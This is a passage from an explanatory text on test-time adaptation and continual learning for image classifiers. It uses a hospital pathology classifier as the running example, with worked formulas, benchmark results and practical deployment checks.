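The online version takes one step per image instead of ten and skips the fourth stage, so it starts each image with the weights as updated on the previous one.

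Training on rotation prediction can improve recognition if the gradients of the two losses point in broadly the same direction, because a small step of size $\eta$ against the gradient of the rotation loss $l_s$ changes the recognition loss $l_m$ by about $-\eta\,\langle\nabla l_m,\nabla l_s\rangle$. Sun and colleagues proved a version of this for smooth convex losses. Deep networks don't meet that condition, but in their experiments the average inner product on a test set correlated strongly with the improvement on that set (0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one, over 75 test sets). Computing $\nabla l_m$ requires a label, so D can't run this check on unlabelled slides.

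The main test was CIFAR-10-C, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of object with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. At the highest severity, error averaged 33.3% after joint training with no updates during deployment, 31.0% with the standard version and 20.4% with the online version. Most of the benefit came from keeping the updates. Neither version noticeably increased error on uncorrupted images.

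The auxiliary task has to suit the images. Rotation training did not help with video frames of aeroplanes, many of which had black margins that revealed the angle. Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, found that rotation training worsened recognition of objects that people photograph from above, which have no natural upright position. A patch of tissue has no upright position either, so rotation would be a poor choice for hospital D.

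Gandelsman and colleagues replaced rotation prediction with image reconstruction. Their method hides 75% of an image, trains the network for 20 steps to fill in the missing parts, classifies the whole image and then restores the original weights. On the most severe corruptions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, average accuracy rose from 32.1% to 43.3%. So training on a single test image can improve accuracy considerably, even without using earlier images. But 20 training steps for every patch would take a lot of computation on a slide with thousands of patches.

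### Tent

Tent, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs no auxiliary task. It does need a network that outputs probabilities and has normalization layers, usually batch normalization. Such a layer rescales each internal feature $x$ in two stages:

$$\bar x = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x' = \gamma\bar x + \beta.$$

In an ordinary network, the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ come from the training data, and training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$. For each batch of deployment images, Tent does the following:

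1. It discards the old $\mu$ and $\sigma$ and computes new ones from the batch. If D's stain makes a feature larger on every patch, subtracting the new mean removes the difference.
2. It classifies the batch and measures the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the model is unsure.
3. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by one gradient step that lowers the entropy. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed.

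By default, the step comes after the prediction, so it only affects later batches.

The entropy of a prediction with class probabilities $p_c$ is $H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$. For a patch that the model considers 70% likely to be normal and 30% likely to be tumour,

$$H(0.7, 0.3) = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) = 0.250 + 0.361 = 0.611.$$

At 90% and 10%,

$$H(0.9, 0.1) = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325.$$

As the model becomes more confident that the patch is normal, the entropy of its prediction nearly halves, whether or not it is right. If the patch contains tumour, the same step makes the model more confident in a wrong prediction.

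Tent relies on confident predictions being right more often than unsure ones, which Wang and colleagues confirmed on corrupted images. All the images in a batch share the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so an adjustment that suits the confident predictions also changes the unsure ones, ideally moving them toward the correct class. With a single prediction, no others share these parameters, and the model could reach zero entropy by giving its first guess a probability of 100%.

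On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, the unadapted network had an error of 40.8%. Recalculating the normalization statistics alone, which involves no learning, reduced it to 17.3%, and Tent reduced it to 14.3%. Almost nine-tenths of Tent's improvement therefore came from recalculating the statistics.

Part of that gain comes from correcting a weakness of batch normalization. Sun and colleagues also tried their plain network with group normalization, which computes its averages within each image. Without adaptation, average error was 46.5% with batch normalization and 34.6% with group normalization. A hospital whose model has no batch normalization should expect a smaller benefit from Tent.

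### What the timing of access changes

Domain adaptation can use the same unlabelled images before release that test-time adaptation uses after it. Sun and colleagues compared the online version of test-time training with their domain adaptation method, UDA-SS. Both trained on rotation prediction, but UDA-SS had the labelled training images and the whole unlabelled test set in advance, while online test-time training received each test image only when it had to classify it. Online test-time training still had lower error on 13 of the 15 corruptions, all except impulse noise and contrast, and its average error was 20.4%, compared with 22.6% for UDA-SS.

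Their explanation is that UDA-SS has to find features that work for both clean and corrupted images, while the online method can forget the clean ones. This is plausible, but it explains a difference between the methods and doesn't show that getting the images later helps. A team that has all the images in advance could run the online method over them before making any predictions, so early access can't be a disadvantage if the team is free to choose its method.

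Wang and colleagues compared the same two approaches and got the opposite order, with errors of 17.5% for test-time training and 16.7% for UDA-SS. Several things had changed at once:

| | Sun and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Group | Batch |
| When the model adapts | As each image arrives | On the whole test set, before the final predictions |
| Auxiliary tasks in UDA-SS | Rotation | Rotation and position |
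| Error of test-time training | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Error of UDA-SS | 22.6% | 16.7% |

On CIFAR-100-C, which has 100 classes, the order reversed again, with 45.0% for test-time training and 47.0% for UDA-SS. None of these rankings isolates the effect of timing. Tent's 14.3% doesn't isolate it either, because in this comparison Tent also adapted to the whole test set before making its final predictions.

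Comparing Tent with and without that head start is a better measure of the effect of late access. On corrupted ImageNet, its error was 44.0% when it adapted while predicting and 42.3% when it adapted first. For a network trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the corresponding errors after one pass were 12.5% and 10.0%. Late access raised the error by about two points in each case. Most of the extra errors are probably on the first images, which the model classifies when it has learned least. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, accuracy had risen a lot after 10,000 images and was still rising at 50,000.

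Early access also lets developers score the adapted model before anyone relies on it, if they have a few labels, and train on the labelled source data during adaptation. Using the source data can make a difference of far more than two points. When Wang and colleagues reversed the direction and moved from MNIST to house numbers, the unadapted network had an error of 71.3%. Tent raised the error to 79.8%, while UDA-SS, which had the source data, reduced it to 38.7%.

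### How adaptation makes a model worse

In the digit experiments, a model trained on house numbers and tested on handwritten digits got more than 80% of its predictions right before adaptation, so making them more confident helped. In the other direction, fewer than 30% were right. Self-training has the same weakness because it also needs an initial model that is mostly correct.

Minimizing entropy can make a model worse even when most of its predictions are correct. Suppose ten patches arrive from a hospital that screens healthy people. The model gives each of the nine normal patches a 10% probability of tumour and the one tumour patch 70%, so all ten predictions are correct. Suppose also that Tent can adjust only a shift added to the log-odds of tumour on every patch. Tent makes the shift negative because this lowers entropy on the nine normal patches, which outweighs the initial rise on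 the tumour patch. At a shift of −2, the normal patches are at 1.5% and the tumour patch is at 24%. Average entropy has fallen from 0.35 to 0.12, but the model now misses the only tumour. If this continues, the model calls every patch normal with complete confidence, which gives the lowest possible entropy. Researchers call this collapse to one class.

Some methods add a loss that pushes the model to predict all classes equally often. That would prevent this collapse, but at a hospital where 10% of patches contain tumour, it would also push the model to flag half of all patches.

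New normalization statistics have a related problem, because they depend on the proportion of tumour patches in the batch. Suppose one feature is 1 or 3 on normal tissue and 5 or 7 on tumours, each equally often, and the network calls a patch tumour when the feature is above the batch average. With equal numbers of normal and tumour patches, the average is 4 and the network classifies every patch correctly. If all the patches are normal, the average is 2, and the network flags half of them. If all are tumours, the average is 6, and the network misses half. Even a well-mixed batch with 10% tumour has an average of only 2.4, so the network calls the normal patches with a value of 3 tumour, although D's stain and scanner match everyone else's. A real network combines many features, so the effect is usually less drastic.

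Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, measured the effect of class-ordered batches on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their adapted model recomputed its normalization statistics and averaged its predictions over each image and its mirror image. It worked well when the images arrived in mixed order or one style at a time. When they arrived one class at a time, its accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unchanged model. Sun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both shuffled their test images, so their results don't measure this effect. A hospital can't shuffle patients who have not arrived yet, and a batch of patches from a healthy person's slide contains only the normal class.

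Small batches make the averages unreliable. The error of an average over $n$ independent patches is about $\sigma/\sqrt n$, which is an eighth of a standard deviation for 64 patches and half of one for 4. *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023) tried batches of 1, 16, 32 and 128 images, and all but one of the adaptation methods got much worse as the batches shrank. Most methods also scored lower when the evaluation counted the time each one needs while new images keep arriving.

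### Long streams and resets

In continual test-time adaptation, the domain keeps changing without warning. D might change its stain supplier in March and its scanner in June. Maharana and colleagues warn that in this setting the model can accumulate errors as well as lose general ability, because it learns from its own wrong answers and then gives more of them.

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, suspected that existing tests were too short to show this. They built the Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark, whose runs each have 7.5 million ImageNet photographs, ten times as many as the usual test. Each photograph has two corruptions. One slowly fades while the other grows, and they calibrated the mixture so that an unadapted network's accuracy stays about the same throughout. They define collapse as accuracy falling below that of the unadapted network.

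The table gives average accuracy at the three levels of difficulty, using the same type of network for every method.

| Method | What it carries from one batch to the next | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalization statistics | Nothing | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | All updates | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | Updates, but 0.1% of the weights return to their original values at each step | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
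| ETA | Updates from selected images | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | The same, with a penalty for moving away from the original weights | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | The same as ETA, with a full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA learns only from confident predictions that differ from the average of its earlier ones. RDumb uses the same loss but adds resets, so comparing the two isolates the effect of resetting. At medium difficulty, resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. The method that only recomputes its statistics never collapsed, because it retains nothing from earlier data. EATA also avoided collapse with this network, but with a vision transformer it scored 38.5% at medium difficulty, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model and 50.2% for RDumb.

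Resets work because adaptation is quick. On single corruptions, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined, so starting over sacrifices little accuracy. On the data that Press and colleagues used to choose the reset interval, accuracy varied little between intervals of 500 steps (46.0%), 1,000 steps (46.7%) and 2,000 steps (46.4%), but was only 42.1% at 125 steps.

These numbers don't transfer directly to slides. With batches of 64, 1,000 steps cover 64,000 images, or about seven slides at the hospital benchmark's average of 9,000 patches per slide. Those seven slides may come from only a few patients.

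*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) criticizes resetting at fixed intervals because accuracy drops sharply after each reset and one interval is unlikely to suit every stream. *RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) resets the model when its predictions show signs of drift, measured by their entropy or by how far their distribution has moved. This added two to three points over fixed resets on the medium version of CCC, in runs of a million images.

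### Choosing settings without labels

Test-time adaptation requires choosing a learning rate, a batch size, a number of steps and a reset interval. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compared ten methods and found these choices extremely difficult, because each update depends on the ones before it. A learning rate that helps on the current batch may make the model worse on later ones, so even tuning with labels for each batch doesn't solve the problem. The results also depended heavily on the quality of the starting model, and no method could handle every kind of shift.

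Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, tested rules for choosing hyperparameters without test labels. These worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only rules that worked consistently used either a few labelled test examples or the pretraining data. Only one adaptation method performed well under every rule, and it restores the original weights at every step.

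*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) reports more encouraging results. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, the settings with the highest accuracy on ordinary in-distribution data came within about one point of the best settings for the corrupted images. Choosing settings this way requires labelled source data, which a hospital that bought only the model lacks. It also works only if accuracy on in-distribution data and accuracy on corrupted data rise and fall together. The long CCC runs are another reason for caution, since a setting that does well for 10,000 images can still collapse over millions.

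Developers can avoid part of the problem by tuning on other shifts in advance. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing all hyperparameters on a set of held-out corruptions and using them unchanged on other datasets. It also recommends comparing against properly tuned simple baselines and starting from the most robust model available.

### Vision methods in 2025 and 2026

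Most recent work still deals with changes in appearance. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* covers more than 400 papers and notes that the large majority address covariate shift, and Maharana and colleagues limit their 2026 survey to it. These methods do not help if D's pathologists follow a different labelling rule.

Adapting to long streams of data also remains difficult. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* finds that the problem extends beyond artificial corruptions to drawings and other artistic versions of objects. It also affects newer methods in which a slowly changing copy of the model supplies the training labels, although this design should in theory prevent it. Niu and colleagues now treat test-time adaptation as one branch of a wider field that covers all ways of improving a system while it is in use.

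Zhang and colleagues ask when a model should adapt at all. Their controller, PORTAL, records the predictions of several versions of the model, including the unchanged one, before requesting a few labels. It then uses the version that looks best for that batch. On the class-ordered stream where the adapted model scored 22.6%, PORTAL scored 51.3%, slightly above the unchanged model. In another PACS experiment, always using the adapted version lowered the score by 5.8 points. With three labels per batch, PORTAL instead raised it by 2.3 points, or by 1.8 when the labelled images were excluded from the score.

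Selective adaptation was not always better than leaving the model unchanged. On VLCS, another set of photographs from several sources, it lowered the score by 0.4 points, while constant adaptation lowered it by 11.3. PORTAL also uses target labels in deployment, unlike Tent, so ranking the two fairly requires noting this difference.

### Checks before hospital D allows updates

The evidence from photographs gives D little reason to let a model update itself without checks. The developers can do the first check before release, and D can do the others with its own slides.

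1. Rehearse with a known hospital. Train on A and B, then feed the model C's slides in the order in which the laboratory scanned them. Repeat this with A and B as the new hospital. Choose the learning rate, batch size and reset interval from these rehearsals, and fix them before D's slides arrive.

2. Run three versions at D for the first weeks: the fixed model, one with new normalization statistics, and one that also learns. Only the fixed model's answers should reach the pathologists. Afterwards, they can label a random sample of the patches on which the versions disagree. If new statistics alone do as well as learning, D should prefer them, because no errors can build up.

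3. Control what goes into a batch. Mixing patches from many patients is safer than using one slide at a time. If 5% of patches contain tumour and they arrive independently, only about 4% of batches of 64 will have none. On a healthy person's slide, every batch will have none.

4. Test bad weeks on purpose. Replay a long run of healthy patients, a quiet day with very few patches, and a switch to a new stain and back again. The adapted model should not do much worse than the fixed one in any of them.

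5. Track the share of patches that each version flags as tumour, and compare it with D's records. Confidence is useless as an alarm, because Tent increases it by design. The size of the weights is no better, since Press and colleagues found that it exploded only after accuracy had already collapsed.

6. Keep 200 labelled patches from D, from as many patients as possible, and have a copy of the current model classify them every night without learning from them. If the patches are independent and the model is about 90% accurate, the normal approximation gives a margin of roughly 4 points (Hoeffding's more cautious bound gives 10). That is enough to notice a collapse but not a slow loss of two or three points. If the score falls clearly below the fixed model's, restore the original weights.

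7. Record which version of the weights produced each answer. A model that keeps its updates may give the same slide different answers on Monday and Friday, and a pathologist who questions a result needs to be able to reproduce it.

8. Restrict who can submit images. Wu et al. (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, attacked six adaptation methods successfully by exploiting the fact that malicious images in a batch can change the answers for the harmless ones.

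## Continual learning as new domains and tasks arrive

Once hospital D's pathologists have checked a few months of the classifier's answers, the supplier has labelled slides from D and can develop the classifier further. In continual learning, this happens again with every hospital that joins, and the shared classifier has to stay accurate at the earlier ones. If the new slides had no labels, the setting would be continual test-time adaptation. *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification* contrasts continual learning with domain adaptation, which aims only for good performance on the new data.

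Training on D's slides alone usually makes the model worse at A, which is called forgetting. The loss on D's slides doesn't measure performance on A, so training can change the weights that A's accuracy depends on.

### The alternative of retraining on everything

The supplier could avoid forgetting by keeping every labelled slide and training a new model on all of them whenever a hospital joins, but this takes more computation. If ten hospitals join one at a time with equal numbers of slides, the supplier trains on 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 hospitals' worth of slides, compared with 10 if it uses each hospital's slides only when they arrive. Continual learning is a separate problem only when limits on storage, privacy or computation rule out full retraining. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, in which the learner has restricted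 access to earlier data, or none.

Storage is seldom the main obstacle. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) estimates that storing CLEAR, a large image dataset, costs at most 6 cents a month, while one training run on it costs about $100. Privacy can make old data unavailable, because hospital A may not let its slides leave the building, or may require the supplier to delete them after a year. The supplier then needs a method that works without old slides, whereas a supplier that can keep everything but can't afford the computation needs a cheaper way to train on it.

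### One set of digits, three scenarios

In *Three types of incremental learning*, van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) classify continual learning by what the model knows at test time. They call each distribution in the sequence a context because researchers use "task" in several senses. Let $x$ be the input, $c$ its context and $y$ its label within that context.

Split MNIST, for example, divides the handwritten digits into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). The model trains on one pair after another and is then tested on a digit such as 3.

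| Scenario | What the model must learn | Question at test time | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | $(x,c)\to y$ | This is a 2 or a 3. Which is it? | 3 |
| Domain-incremental | $x\to y$ | Is this digit even or odd? | Odd |
| Class-incremental | $x\to(c,y)$ | Which of the ten digits is this? | 3 |

The training images and their order are the same in all three scenarios. The model also receives the pair in the task-incremental scenario, doesn't need to identify it in the domain-incremental scenario, and must infer it in the class-incremental scenario.

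The textbook's classification has no class-incremental setting. In its task-incremental setting, developers switch the output layer to suit each task, so somebody must know which task an input belongs to. Suppose the supplier adds two types of tumour every year, and the model must choose among all the types so far. The model isn't given the year in which its developers added the type on a given slide, which makes the problem much harder than in the task-incremental setting. A reader of the textbook's table would still pick the task-incremental row, because the set of answers has changed.

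The two classifications also differ on the hospital example. The two possible labels are the same at every hospital, so the problem is domain-incremental in the textbook's classification. But the supplier usually knows which hospital a slide came from. If the model may use that information at test time, van de Ven and colleagues would call the problem task-incremental, and methods that keep separate weights for each hospital can be used. Readers therefore need to check whether a method receives the context at test time, whatever the paper calls its setting. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) gives an extreme case in which each task contains only one class, so knowing the task reveals the label.

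### Replay, weight penalties and separate parameters

Replay mixes examples from earlier contexts into each new round of training. In the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested, every training step uses equal numbers of new and stored images. With $N$ contexts so far, the loss is

$$\frac1N L_{\text{new}} + \Big(1-\frac1N\Big)L_{\text{replay}}.$$

When a fifth hospital joins, its slides get 20% of the training weight and the stored slides from the earlier hospitals get the rest. A supplier that can't keep real slides can train a second network to generate artificial ones and replay those.

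Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, needs no old images. After training on hospital A, it stores the value $a_i$ of each weight $\theta_i$ and an estimate $F_i$ of how strongly the model's predictions at A depend on that weight. During training on B, it minimizes

$$L_B(\theta) + \tfrac12\lambda\,\big[F_1(\theta_1-a_1)^2 + F_2(\theta_2-a_2)^2 + \dots\big].$$

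The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value. $F_i$ sets the spring's stiffness for weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how much A matters compared with B. To compute $F_i$, the developers take the derivative of the label's log-probability with respect to weight $i$, square it, and average over A's images.

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the weights given both datasets is $\log p(D_B\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid D_A)$. The second term contains everything the model learned from A. EWC approximates $p(\theta\mid D_A)$ with a Gaussian centred on the old weights, with precision $F_i$ for weight $i$.

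Suppose two weights are at 0 after training on A, B's loss for each is $\tfrac12(\theta_i-1)^2$, and $\lambda=1$. Training on B would move both weights to 1 without the penalty, but the penalty stops each at $1/(1+F_i)$. A weight with $F_i=9$ therefore moves only to 0.1, and a weight with $F_i=0.1$ moves to 0.91. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to every weight equally, the network couldn't learn the new task properly.

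Chaudhry and colleagues point out that the gradients can be nearly zero once the model fits the old data well. $F_i$ is then nearly zero too, so EWC protects almost nothing. The original EWC also stores a set of importances for every earlier task, while their variant, EWC++, keeps one running average.

Giving each hospital its own output layer, a few separate layers, or a complete network can prevent forgetting. With complete networks, training D's can't change A's, so there is no forgetting. Otherwise, forgetting can occur only through changes to the shared layers. This approach requires a way to choose which weights to use, and a new hospital with few labels benefits from the others only if its network shares layers with theirs or starts as a copy of one of theirs.

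### A comparison under the same conditions

Van de Ven and colleagues compared these strategies in all three scenarios, using similar networks. They tested them on the digits and on Split CIFAR-100, which divides small photographs of 100 kinds of object into ten groups of ten kinds. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over all contexts and over 20 runs for the digits and 10 for Split CIFAR-100.

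| Method | Digits: task | Digits: domain | Digits: class | Objects: task | Objects: domain | Objects: class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 84.3 | 60.1 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Separate networks | 99.6 | – | – | 76.8 | – | – |
| EWC | 99.1 | 63.0 | 20.6 | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.2 | 21.9 | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 95.6 | 90.4 | 71.4 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
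| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 99.0 | 93.8 | 88.8 | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Training on everything at once | 99.7 | 98.6 | 98.2 | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

LwF, or learning without forgetting, records the old model's predictions on the new images and penalizes changes to them.

On the same digits, EWC scored 99.1% when given the pair that contains the digit and 20.6% when it had to choose among all ten digits. A model that recognized only the last pair would score about 20%. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that penalties fail here because they preserve only what the model has already learned. The model learned to tell 0 from 1 and later 2 from 3, but never 1 from 2. Replay puts both digits in the same batch, so the model can learn to tell them apart. Another solution is to train a separate generative model for each class and choose the class whose model fits the image best, which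 scored 93.8% on the digits and 46.8% on the objects.

The domain-incremental digit task is a poor substitute for hospital data because its "even" class combines 0 with 2, which look quite different, whereas tumours at hospital D resemble tumours at hospital A. EWC would probably forget less at a new hospital than it did on the digits, where it scored 63.0%. Van de Ven and colleagues also consider such splits less realistic for domain-incremental learning.

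Replay was the only strategy among the best in all three scenarios, but the number of stored images matters. A hundred images per class is under 2% of the training data for a digit and 20% for a kind of object. Even with that larger share, class-incremental replay on the objects ended 12 points below training on all the data. Replaying generated images failed on the objects, although the generator was small. A hospital that wants to replace real slides with generated ones should first test whether the generated slides work.

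In the task-incremental scenario, using a separate network for each task beat both EWC and replay of stored images. Together, the separate networks had no more parameters than the single network that the other methods used. A method that performs worse than this baseline has gained nothing overall from sharing weights between tasks.

### Measuring forgetting

Suppose the supplier had started with hospital A alone and added B and C later. The table gives accuracy in percent at each hospital after each round of training.

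| After training on | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | – | – |
| B | 97 | 93 | – |
| C | 80 | 88 | 94 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, write $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training on task $i$. With $T$ tasks, they define the final average accuracy and the backward transfer as

$$\text{ACC}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}R_{T,i},\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(R_{T,i}-R_{i,i}\big).$$

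For the three hospitals,

$$\text{ACC}=\frac{80+88+94}{3}=87.3\%,\qquad \text{BWT}=\frac{(80-95)+(88-93)}{2}=-10\text{ points}.$$

Hospital C doesn't count towards backward transfer because the model has learned nothing since training on C. Negative values mean forgetting. A positive value would mean that training on later hospitals had improved the model's performance at earlier ones, as training on B briefly did for A.

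Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting by subtracting the final accuracy from the best earlier accuracy, not from the accuracy just after learning. Forgetting is then 17 points at A and 5 at B, or 11 on average. *FreeMOCA* (2026) uses the name backward transfer for an average over all the later rounds, which here gives $(2-15-5)/3=-6$ points. Papers can therefore report −10, 11 or −6 for the same model, so readers need to check each paper's formula before comparing results.

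A model that never learns anything new also forgets nothing, so measuring forgetting alone can't reveal a failure to learn. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested 20 tasks of rotated digits, with one pass through the data. Small separate networks, one for each task, had a backward transfer of zero but an average accuracy of only 56%. Their method, GEM, stores examples and changes any update that would raise the loss on them. It reached 86% with a backward transfer of +5 points. To detect a failure to learn, Chaudhry and colleagues also measure intransigence, which is the accuracy of a model trained on all the data minus the continual learner's accuracy on the newest task. If joint training would give 96% at C and the continual learner gets 94%, the intransigence is 2 points.

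An average also hides losses at individual hospitals. The average accuracy here is 87.3%, but hospital A's accuracy fell by 15 points, so the supplier should report each hospital's accuracy separately.

### Comparisons with equal memory and computation

Storing more examples can change which method scores higher. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested GEM and iCaRL, which also stores examples, on CIFAR-100. GEM scored 48.7% with 200 stored examples and 65.4% with 5,120. It beat iCaRL whenever both stored the same number, but iCaRL with 1,280 examples scored 49.4%, higher than GEM with 200. Computing time also differed between methods. On digits with scrambled pixels, ordinary training took 11 seconds, GEM 77 and EWC 179.

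Prabhu and colleagues limited computation but let every method keep all its old data. Their simple baseline drew random examples from everything stored, with an equal number per class in most comparisons. Methods that needed extra computation got fewer training steps. Distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old one's outputs, got two-thirds as many, and rules for choosing examples that needed a lot of computation got half as many.

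No method consistently beat the baseline. On a stream of landmark photographs in upload order, the baseline averaged 35.7% and a leading distillation method 26.4%. The gap between them at the end of the stream shrank from 11.4 points with 40 steps per round to 3.9 with 400, which suggests that distillation mainly needed more computation. A model trained only on the newest images completely forgot the old classes. These results favour plain replay if the supplier can keep all the slides, but they don't apply if it has to delete them.

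Tuning can create a less visible inequality. Someone who runs the whole sequence with several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the best one has used data from hospitals that join only after a real supplier would have to choose. A large 2025 test on web text avoided this by tuning on only the first ten of 114 monthly rounds.

### Continuing to train or starting again

That test, from *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025), also compared continual learning with periodic retraining. It used language models with 3 billion parameters and web pages collected from 2013 to 2024. The continual models trained on one month of pages at a time. Periodic retraining produced a series of seven models, each trained from scratch about two years after the last. The table gives the loss on held-out pages minus that of a model trained on all the months together, so lower is better. A token is a word or part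 of one.

| Method | Training tokens | Loss on earlier months | Loss on the current month |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| EWC | 440 billion | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Half new data, half replay | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 440 billion | −0.003 | 0.050 |
| Retraining about every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 |

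The methods in both replay rows also start each month with a lower learning rate than the month before. Half replay almost matched retraining on old pages and beat it on current ones, with 2.6 times less computation. Part of its advantage on current pages comes from being updated monthly, while a retrained model can be almost two years old. Giving every month an equal share of the training data worked less well on current pages because by the hundredth month only 1% of the data is new.

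Compared with training on new data only, half replay improved predictions of documentation for NumPy, an old programming library, but worsened them for PyTorch, which appeared in 2016. Much of the replayed text was older than PyTorch. If hospital A replaces its scanner, training on its old slides may likewise take time without helping any future patient. The requirement to preserve earlier performance should therefore cover only the kinds of slide that hospitals still produce.

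Even when all the old data is available, continuing to train an existing network may save no computation over training a new one. In *Same accuracy, twice as fast*, Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025) trained a network on 70 of the CIFAR-100 classes and then continued on all 100. It learned no faster than a new network and ended slightly less accurate (65.3% against 65.9%), because trained networks can lose some of their ability to learn. They therefore shrank the old weights to 40% of their size and added a little random noise before continuing. They also penalized distance from the random starting weights, used the easiest and hardest old images less often, and lowered the learning rate sooner. Together, these changes matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch with 2.7 times less computation. The changes also raised the final accuracy when the new data had the same classes in a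 different domain (customers' photographs after a shop's product pictures), although plain continuation was nearly as fast there.

### Results with pretrained models

Most classical methods come from experiments with small networks trained from scratch. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) warns that the conclusions from these experiments may not carry over to large pretrained models, and cites studies in which pretraining reduced forgetting but didn't eliminate it. A good pretrained network may already compute most of the features needed for a new hospital's data, so its weights have to change less.

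Many methods therefore freeze most of the network and train a small part, as Chen, He and Chen (2025) note in *Forward-Only Continual Learning*. Whether this is enough depends on the pretraining. When Prabhu and colleagues trained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet, the final accuracy was 23.7 points lower than with full training. The gap was only 9.5 points for a network also pretrained on a billion Instagram images.

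Simple baselines can still outperform methods built on newer, larger models. In *Pruned Adaptation Modules*, Gok Yildirim, Yildirim and Vanschoren (2026) froze most of a pretrained ResNet, an older type of image network, and added a few sparse layers for each task. This outperformed leading class-incremental methods built on foundation models, with up to about six times fewer parameters in total.

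Replay also remains common when developers continue to pretrain language models, and recent work tries to better choose when and how much to replay. Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *When to Review*, use an algorithm designed for flashcards to schedule each old example according to how well the model recalls it. This recovered 5 to 37 points of the accuracy on old knowledge that training without replay had lost, depending on the model's size. *Replay on Demand* (2026) makes old and new examples compete for the same training time, so the share of replay depends on the model's current state instead of a fixed ratio.

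A model can lose accuracy on an old task and still retain the knowledge needed for it. Hou and colleagues describe research on language models in which part of the apparent forgetting was recoverable, because the model had only stopped applying its knowledge to the old task. Freezing the lowest layers largely prevented this. If the classifier gets worse at A, the supplier can briefly retrain only the output layer on a few of A's slides. A quick recovery would show that the classifier still has the features for A's tumours.

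### Choosing a method for the hospitals

If the hospitals let the supplier keep their slides, the supplier should start with a pretrained model and, at each update, replay equal numbers of stored slides from every hospital. Occasionally retraining on all the slides shows how much accuracy the supplier loses by making smaller updates in between. If the supplier can keep only a few slides, it should choose them from many patients.

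A developer that can't keep any old slides can give each hospital its own small set of weights on top of a frozen shared network, since it knows which hospital each slide comes from. If the model must also serve hospitals that never supplied labels, EWC is worth comparing with this approach. If the model must tell new tumour types from old ones, the digit results suggest that a weight penalty such as EWC is unlikely to be enough on its own.

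Each update should pass a test at every hospital before release. A hospital that won't share slides can run the test itself and report only the accuracy. If the update is worse at A, the supplier can leave A on the previous version while the other hospitals move to the new one.

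## Zero-shot, few-shot and meta-learning for a new task

Hospital D may want a classifier for a task that A, B and C never asked for, such as identifying which of four types of tumour a patch contains. The existing classifier has no outputs for these types, and adapting it to D's stain won't add them. The developers need a method that can learn a new task from very little information.

### A new task, a new domain, or both

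| Case | Domain | Task |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns the handwritten digits 0 to 4, then has to tell apart 5 to 9 from the same collection | Same | New |
| The tumour classifier moves to hospital D | New | Same |
| Hospital D wants the type of tumour | New | New |

Mucsányi and colleagues use the digits as an exception to their rule that a new task usually brings a new domain. But pictures of 5 to 9 are distributed differently from pictures of 0 to 4, so the example works only if "domain" means the whole collection. Predicting a patient's age from the slides that A, B and C already have is a clearer example, because only the labels change.

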